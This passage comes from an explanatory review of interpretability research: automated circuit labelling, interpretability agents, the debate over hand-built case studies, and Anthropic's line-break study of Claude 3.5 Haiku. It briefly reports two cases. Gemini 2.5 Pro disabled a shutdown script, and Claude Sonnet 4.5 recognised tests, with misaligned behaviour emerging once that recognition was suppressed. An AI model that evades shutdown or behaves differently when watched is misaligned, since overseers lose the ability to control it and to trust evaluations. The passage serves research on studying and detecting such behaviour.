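| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The groups clearly affect the answers, but several labels describe their effects poorly. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, although its label suggests a safeguard. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group is for following instructions in general.

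Predicting the result of an intervention is a harder test of a label. Birardi and Paulo (2026) run this test on Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. A language model writes four or five short sentences related to the original prompt, and fixed rules name each feature by the words it responds to in them. Birardi and Paulo then, for example, suppress the groups of features for Indiana and amplify those for Minnesota. If the labels are right, Gemma should answer with the capital of Minnesota.

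With Texas as the target, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 when people had made the groups and none with random features. The rates for other subjects varied widely:

| Subject | Automatic groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

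These are best-case rates, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap and searched for a strength that worked. They ran the same strength search for the random features, so the gap between the columns is still good evidence that the labels pick out causally relevant features, though much weaker evidence for painters than for states. They could not tell whether the failures came from their labels, the graphs or the transcoder.

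### Circuits made of neurons

ADAG builds its graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, without a transcoder. It follows the same four researchers' earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which reports that a circuit of neurons can be about as small as a circuit of sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers had turned to trained features because they believed single neurons were too hard to interpret.

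If the result holds widely, it removes several problems with transcoders. Neurons come with the model, so nobody has to train a substitute for each new model. The graph also needs no error nodes, and there is no sparsity penalty that could split a helix into separate features.

The program uses relevance patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the sum of the five highest logits, and keeps the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of that sum. The resulting circuits, like ordinary attribution graphs, don't show why an attention head attended where it did.

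Neurons may be harder to label than transcoder features. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on the 100 capital-city prompts, it put 21.6% of neurons into groups, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont.

However, that pipeline describes a neuron by the texts that activate it most, which may not work well for neurons. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Labelling the same neurons by their inputs and effects on the prompt would show whether the problem is with the neurons or the descriptions.

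### Agents that explain a circuit

An *agent* in these studies is a language model that plans experiments, runs them with software tools and revises its ideas. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including those for IOI, greater-than and coloured objects, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, and another language model judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones.

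The agent agreed with the published accounts fairly often but rarely completely. It did no better overall than the same language model given a fixed set of experimental results and one attempt at an explanation. Haklay and colleagues give three reasons to distrust such comparisons:

- **Memory.** Claude could list the IOI heads and their roles without running any experiment. It did use the evidence to some extent, since its accuracy fell sharply when the results were more than 70% random noise.
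- **Guessing.** For other tasks, such as tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess a plausible algorithm without any experiments.
- **Doubtful answer keys.** Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token got its highest attention score only 42% of the time.

Their alternative needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They separately swapped the part that determines where a head attends and the part that copies, then averaged the two changes in predictions. From these averages, they scored how much closer heads are to others in their own group than to heads outside it. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28. The score measures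 whether heads belong together, so it cannot show that a group's label is right.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small transformers that researchers had trained to follow known programs. Their agent, HyVE, examines a component, proposes a role and designs an intervention to test it, with up to three proposals per component. It also has to infer what the whole circuit does. The four versions used different language models:

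| Language model | Right category of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right account of the whole task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look because there are only five categories, and always choosing the most common one would be right for 72 of the 163 components (44%).

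The agents failed mostly at the testing stage. In a sample of 17 components, the proposals from the three stronger models almost always followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because it mishandled array shapes or misused a library. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran but designed weaker tests. Skipping the testing stage lowered the share of tasks that the agents explained correctly by 1 to 14 percentage points.

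Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It explained the whole task as often as HyVE did with the same language model (77%), but this score measures only the final answer, not how the agent reached it. The agent ran an intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 inferred the task from the examples without loading the model under study.

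The researchers then tried HyVE on ten components that help Llama-3-8B add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight descriptions right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one right and seven wrong. Gemini had written the best descriptions for the small transformers, so success on those does not predict success on a real language model. Its usual mistake was to treat a component as a cause because the component's output was related to the answer.

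### What a person still has to judge

Both agent studies started from finished circuits for behaviours that people had chosen, so their success rates cover only the naming and testing of parts. Patel and colleagues came closest to automating the choice of behaviour by labelling 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 rated each graph on five criteria, including whether it contained an intermediate idea missing from both the prompt and the answer. The researchers then read ten graphs and found two interesting.

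In one of these, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text did not mention water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning to name a river. They report no intervention on these features, which may simply make "Fork" more likely without any planning. The screening saves reading time, but people wrote the criteria and decided which graphs were worth studying. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) chooses which features to investigate, but it explains individual features, not whole behaviours.

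Language models can write good variations on a prompt. For example, the agent that Haklay and colleagues built changed the verb in an IOI sentence to test whether an attention head responds only to giving. A person still has to set the original task and decide which variations count as the same behaviour, and that decision determines which circuit the search returns.

Naming features now takes less labour, but the labels still need checking, because a label can score well and explain nothing about the calculation. The check has to test whether a label predicts the result of an intervention, and choosing a fair comparison takes judgement. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Measuring only this suppression would have shown nothing about the labels, but measuring the switch to a particular new answer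 did distinguish them from chance.

Better models and software may fix the agents' coding errors, but they will not necessarily stop an agent from skipping a test or accepting one that could not have failed. For now, a person has to read the record of experiments as well as the explanation, so Khan and colleagues recommend that agents leave failed and unfinished experiments visible.

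## Whether hand-built case studies are still worth doing

Because so much of a case study still needs human judgement, researchers have to decide whether it is worth their time. The case against has four premises:

1. A case study costs months of expert work.
2. Its account does not hold beyond the prompts used to find it.
3. The account is incomplete even on those prompts.
4. Understanding a circuit has not beaten simpler methods on practical tasks.

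### Positions in the debate

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make versions of all four claims and conclude that the whole project is misguided. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing each molecule. They argue that a large model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind leaves out the rare cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. They would shift effort to *representation engineering*, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. Hendrycks works on this alternative himself.

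Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) takes a milder position and explains why Neel Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

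The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in these tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted the direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple direction, despite years of effort on them. The DeepMind team acknowledges that subtracting the direction could have caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts that it did.

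The team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It does not call the work useless or ask people to stop, but it argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It is more sceptical of studies of GPT-2 small, because such models are so different from current systems that a finding may be a quirk of those models. It would still support such a study if it had a convincing goal and proxy task.

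Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied within days. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two reasons to aim for full understanding:

- Some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour, such as whether it is secretly working against its users. Looking inside could settle in one step what many outward tests leave unclear, much as a debugger does for a programmer.
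- Future systems will probably differ from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could reach this goal. To be sure of an explanation, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. Self-repair and heads that push against the right answer make this hard to show, even approximately.

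The sharpest criticism of DeepMind's position came from a commenter defending basic science, who argued that nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin justifying their work by its expected benefits within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that this may be right and wants some of the field to work this way, but it expects that too many researchers will choose such work because they enjoy it. It recommends limiting open exploration to about two weeks, then looking for an objective test of any findings.

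Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answers with the example of Galileo, who pointed his telescope at the sky when its practical use was spotting ships. After a reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the astronomical questions of his day, Bau agreed and added this to the essay. The example supports curiosity about a well-chosen question more than exploration without a question.

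Both sides accept that an insight should eventually pass an objective test, and they disagree mainly about when. DeepMind praises Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which explores first and uses such tests as a final check. Researchers on one project that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they produced anything testable. DeepMind attributes the team's success partly to early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

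Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that young sciences depend on observations that nobody can yet quantify. Biologists had to discover cells before they could count them. A single score helps choose between a few known hypotheses, but interpretability researchers often do not know which hypotheses to consider. They report that a change to how their own group trained feature dictionaries looked promising on summary statistics until people inspected the features.

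One proposed way to separate real findings from wishful ones is to look for a *signal of structure*, which is a pattern too complex to be chance that cannot have come from the measuring method or any other source. The second condition is harder to meet. For example, some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produce striking pictures, but most of the structure in them comes from the image itself and not from the network.

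The IOI circuit supports the warning about single numbers, since it has a high faithfulness score but reproduces few of the model's errors. But qualitative inspection can mislead too. Several people could look at head 10.7 on IOI prompts and agree that it is harmful, because those prompts make it look harmful.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

Many texts in a model's training data, such as old emails and legal rulings, have a fixed maximum line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in these texts. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025, a year after it released the model.

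Deciding when to break a line is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives tokens without their lengths. In one example, the maximum line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, so 8 remain. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line.

To test many cases, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku was predicting the breaks reliably by the third line. An attribution graph then gave them a first outline of the computation:

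1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line contains.
2. Other heads, called *boundary heads*, compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters remain.
3. Near the end of the model, the estimate meets features for the expected next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word will not fit.

For the first step, each head attends to the last line break. The heads roughly multiply the number of tokens since that break by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

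Ten features represent the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The features mark points along this curve, so the features and the curve describe the same thing. The curve is the simpler description, and the researchers call the extra difficulty of the feature description a "complexity tax".

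The curve also makes the second step possible. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, an attention head could only multiply them. The result would keep growing with the count and would not peak near the end of the line. On a circle, a head can instead rotate one position and compare it with the other:

score = cos(θ_count + δ − θ_width)

Here θ is the angle of a position on the circle, and δ is the head's fixed rotation. As an invented example, suppose each character spans 6° and δ is 30°, or five characters. For a line width of 50, the score is 1 when the line has 45 characters, 0.5 at 35, and −0.87 at 20. The head therefore responds most strongly five characters before the limit. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its boundary heads use this kind of rotation.

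One boundary head cannot precisely estimate how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. After finding one, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there were others. The outputs of several heads with different rotations add up to a precise estimate.

The causal evidence for the count is good. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from one early layer, the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, this changed whether Haiku broke the line. But the ripples in the curve are weak evidence about the model. A simulation with no language model produced similar ripples when it packed many points into a few dimensions so that each stayed near its neighbours. Under Olah and Jermyn's second condition, the ripples would not count as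 a signal of structure.

The study also produced a new way to make the model fail. Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads in other kinds of text and found that some attend to the string "@@", a marker used in records of code changes, where a line's count may need to start somewhere other than the last line break. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, to which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

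Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that distracted the counting heads more also tended to do more damage, which supports the account because the test could have contradicted it.

Gurnee and colleagues say the geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time, though they do not say how long the whole project took. Their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, failed. They were looking for a combination of quantities that the model stores separately, and they did not expect the model to represent line width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the features, although even these were confusing until they tested them on the artificial texts.

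Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, handles uncertainty about the count, or deals with words that span several tokens. A simple boundary between "fits" and "does not fit", drawn from averaged activations, scored 0.91 on real data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Evidence from other models is preliminary. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the analysis on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and disputes part of Anthropic's account.

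### Models with sparse weights

Researchers can also change the model instead of the method. Leo Gao describes an OpenAI project that trained new language models with *sparse weights*, meaning most of them are zero. Each unit then connects to few others, so fewer parts can contribute to any one behaviour.

The 26 heads in the IOI circuit have 64 channels each (the dimensions in which a head computes), or 1,664 in total. According to Gao, circuits in the sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A researcher can often understand one of these circuits completely in a day.

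The test for these circuits was also stricter than usual. The OpenAI team replaced everything outside a circuit with averages over all the training data rather than over prompts for the same task, so the circuit itself had to supply information such as "a name comes next".

The comparison with IOI has limits, as Gao acknowledges. These models are new, so a small circuit in one of them does not explain any model that people already use. The day's work also doesn't include developing and training the models. Neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The test is also still weaker than the strictest one available.

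Gao does not expect the approach to scale to the most advanced models. He hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use the patterns in it to design methods for larger models. He also suggests training a sparse model to match an existing one on a narrow set of texts, which, if it worked, would answer the most serious objection to the project.

### How well the four premises hold

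The claim that hand-built case studies take a lot of work is strongest for large existing models. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the Chinchilla study, which they say took months of intensive work and explained only part of one multiple-choice skill. Automated searches have since made it much easier to find the relevant parts of a model, and Gao's circuits take a day to understand. Neither advance would have removed the main difficulty in the line-breaking study, which was working out what the model was representing. Published studies rarely include an estimate of the time involved, which would help readers judge whether the result was worth the work.

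The claim that accounts do not extend beyond the prompts they were built on is mostly right for lists of components, as the variants of IOI and the box-tracking task showed. A commenter on Gao's post asked whether there might be a good explanation of a model on each small region of its possible inputs but none that covers them all, and nobody has ruled this out.

Descriptions of what components do have generalized better, as induction and copy suppression show. The line-breaking study covers a range of line widths, and the same heads' response to "@@" also misled Haiku when researchers asked it directly which of two texts was shorter. Studying a behaviour that is common in training data therefore gives some protection against findings that don't generalize, although the line-breaking study's main dataset was still artificial.

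The best-supported premise is that circuit explanations are incomplete. The original IOI circuit does not account for most of GPT-2 small's errors, and the line-breaking study lists several steps that it does not explain. The DeepMind team suspects that models combine some clear structure, which drives most of a behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics that researchers have barely begun to explain. Adding parts to a circuit can reduce the gap, as it did for IOI, but it makes the circuit much larger.

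An account that misses rare cases cannot support a guarantee that a model is safe, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue. But it can still identify a real mechanism, and a mechanism that explains most cases may be what a researcher needs to form the next hypothesis.

The fourth premise, about practical tasks, is the most damaging. The DeepMind team found that classifiers built from sparse features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, though it had expected them to. The team also studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Tracing a circuit would have taken far more work, and the team saw no need to try it.

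Most of this evidence concerns sparse autoencoders rather than circuits, so it does not rule out that circuits could help. The best practical result from a circuit is the repair of GPT-2 Medium's performance on the coloured-objects task. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the repair, so it is a good test of their explanation but not a useful tool.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if the field judges interpretability only against simpler methods, it will keep whatever wins the comparison, which may not be the work that produces the most understanding. This objection is fair when understanding is the goal, but it does not help someone who claims that a circuit study will improve safety, because that claim is about practical results. The DeepMind team's standard also covers more than comparisons between methods. It accepts a specific prediction from an explanation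 as a proxy task, including a prediction that a handcrafted example will make the model fail. The "@@" test meets this standard.

### Three purposes for a new study

A newcomer can learn path patching by repeating the IOI study, which has a published answer and well-documented flaws, so teaching newcomers does not require new circuits. New studies can teach experienced researchers where a method breaks down. The failed start of the line-breaking project, for example, showed that a probe can predict accurately while assuming the wrong structure. The probe treated the character count as one number and predicted it almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), although the model stores the count on a curve.

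The best reason to do a new case study is that it can produce concepts for other researchers to use. "Copy suppression" was first used to explain two odd heads in the IOI circuit, and later to explain heads that work against induction. The line-breaking study adds the idea of attention heads that compare two quantities by rotating curves, which other researchers can now look for in tasks involving dates, lengths or positions. A concept can be useful even when the study behind it is incomplete or covers few prompts, as long as someone tests it elsewhere. Olah and Jermyn's argument applies most clearly here, because the researchers could not have known from a score that they should look for a curve.

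A new hand-built study is least likely to be useful for explaining a model in use. Companies replace their models quickly, and a study may take longer to finish than a model stays current. There is also a conflict over which behaviours to study. Gurnee and colleagues advise choosing behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these tend to have clear mechanisms. But the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as deception, may be rare and inconsistent, and may not have clear mechanisms.

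Leo Gao's first argument is still the strongest one for attempting a hand-built case study. If two explanations of a dangerous behaviour predict the same outputs, reading the model's reasoning or changing its prompt may not show which is right, but studying its internals could. Such a study makes sense after simpler methods have failed, and it needs only enough detail to decide between the explanations. No hand-built circuit has yet settled a question of this kind in a deployed model, so a proposal to do so should be treated as uncertain to succeed.

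A researcher choosing a project today has better reasons to study a common behaviour with an unfamiliar mechanism than to find another circuit in GPT-2 small. An exception is a project that uses GPT-2 small to test a method, because the results can be checked against earlier work on that model.

### What a new study should report

- **Purpose:** which of the three purposes it serves, and what result would count as failure.
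- **Behaviour:** how often it occurs in ordinary text, and how often the model gets it right.
- **Variants:** separate results for each wording, order and length of prompt, as well as the average.
- **Faithfulness:** the formula, the baseline, the type of ablation, and whether the test covers connections or only components.
- **Errors:** the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduces.
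- **Stability:** how much the circuit changes across repeated searches and between search methods.
- **Specificity:** how much damage the same ablation does to unrelated tasks.
- **Self-repair:** direct and total effects for the components that the account treats as most important.
- **Prediction:** at least one new failure or intervention result, written down before the test.
- **Comparison:** what prompting, probing or steering achieved on the same question.
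- **Gaps:** the steps that the account does not explain, including any that the researchers tried and failed to explain.
- **Cost:** researcher time and computing, including the attempts that failed.
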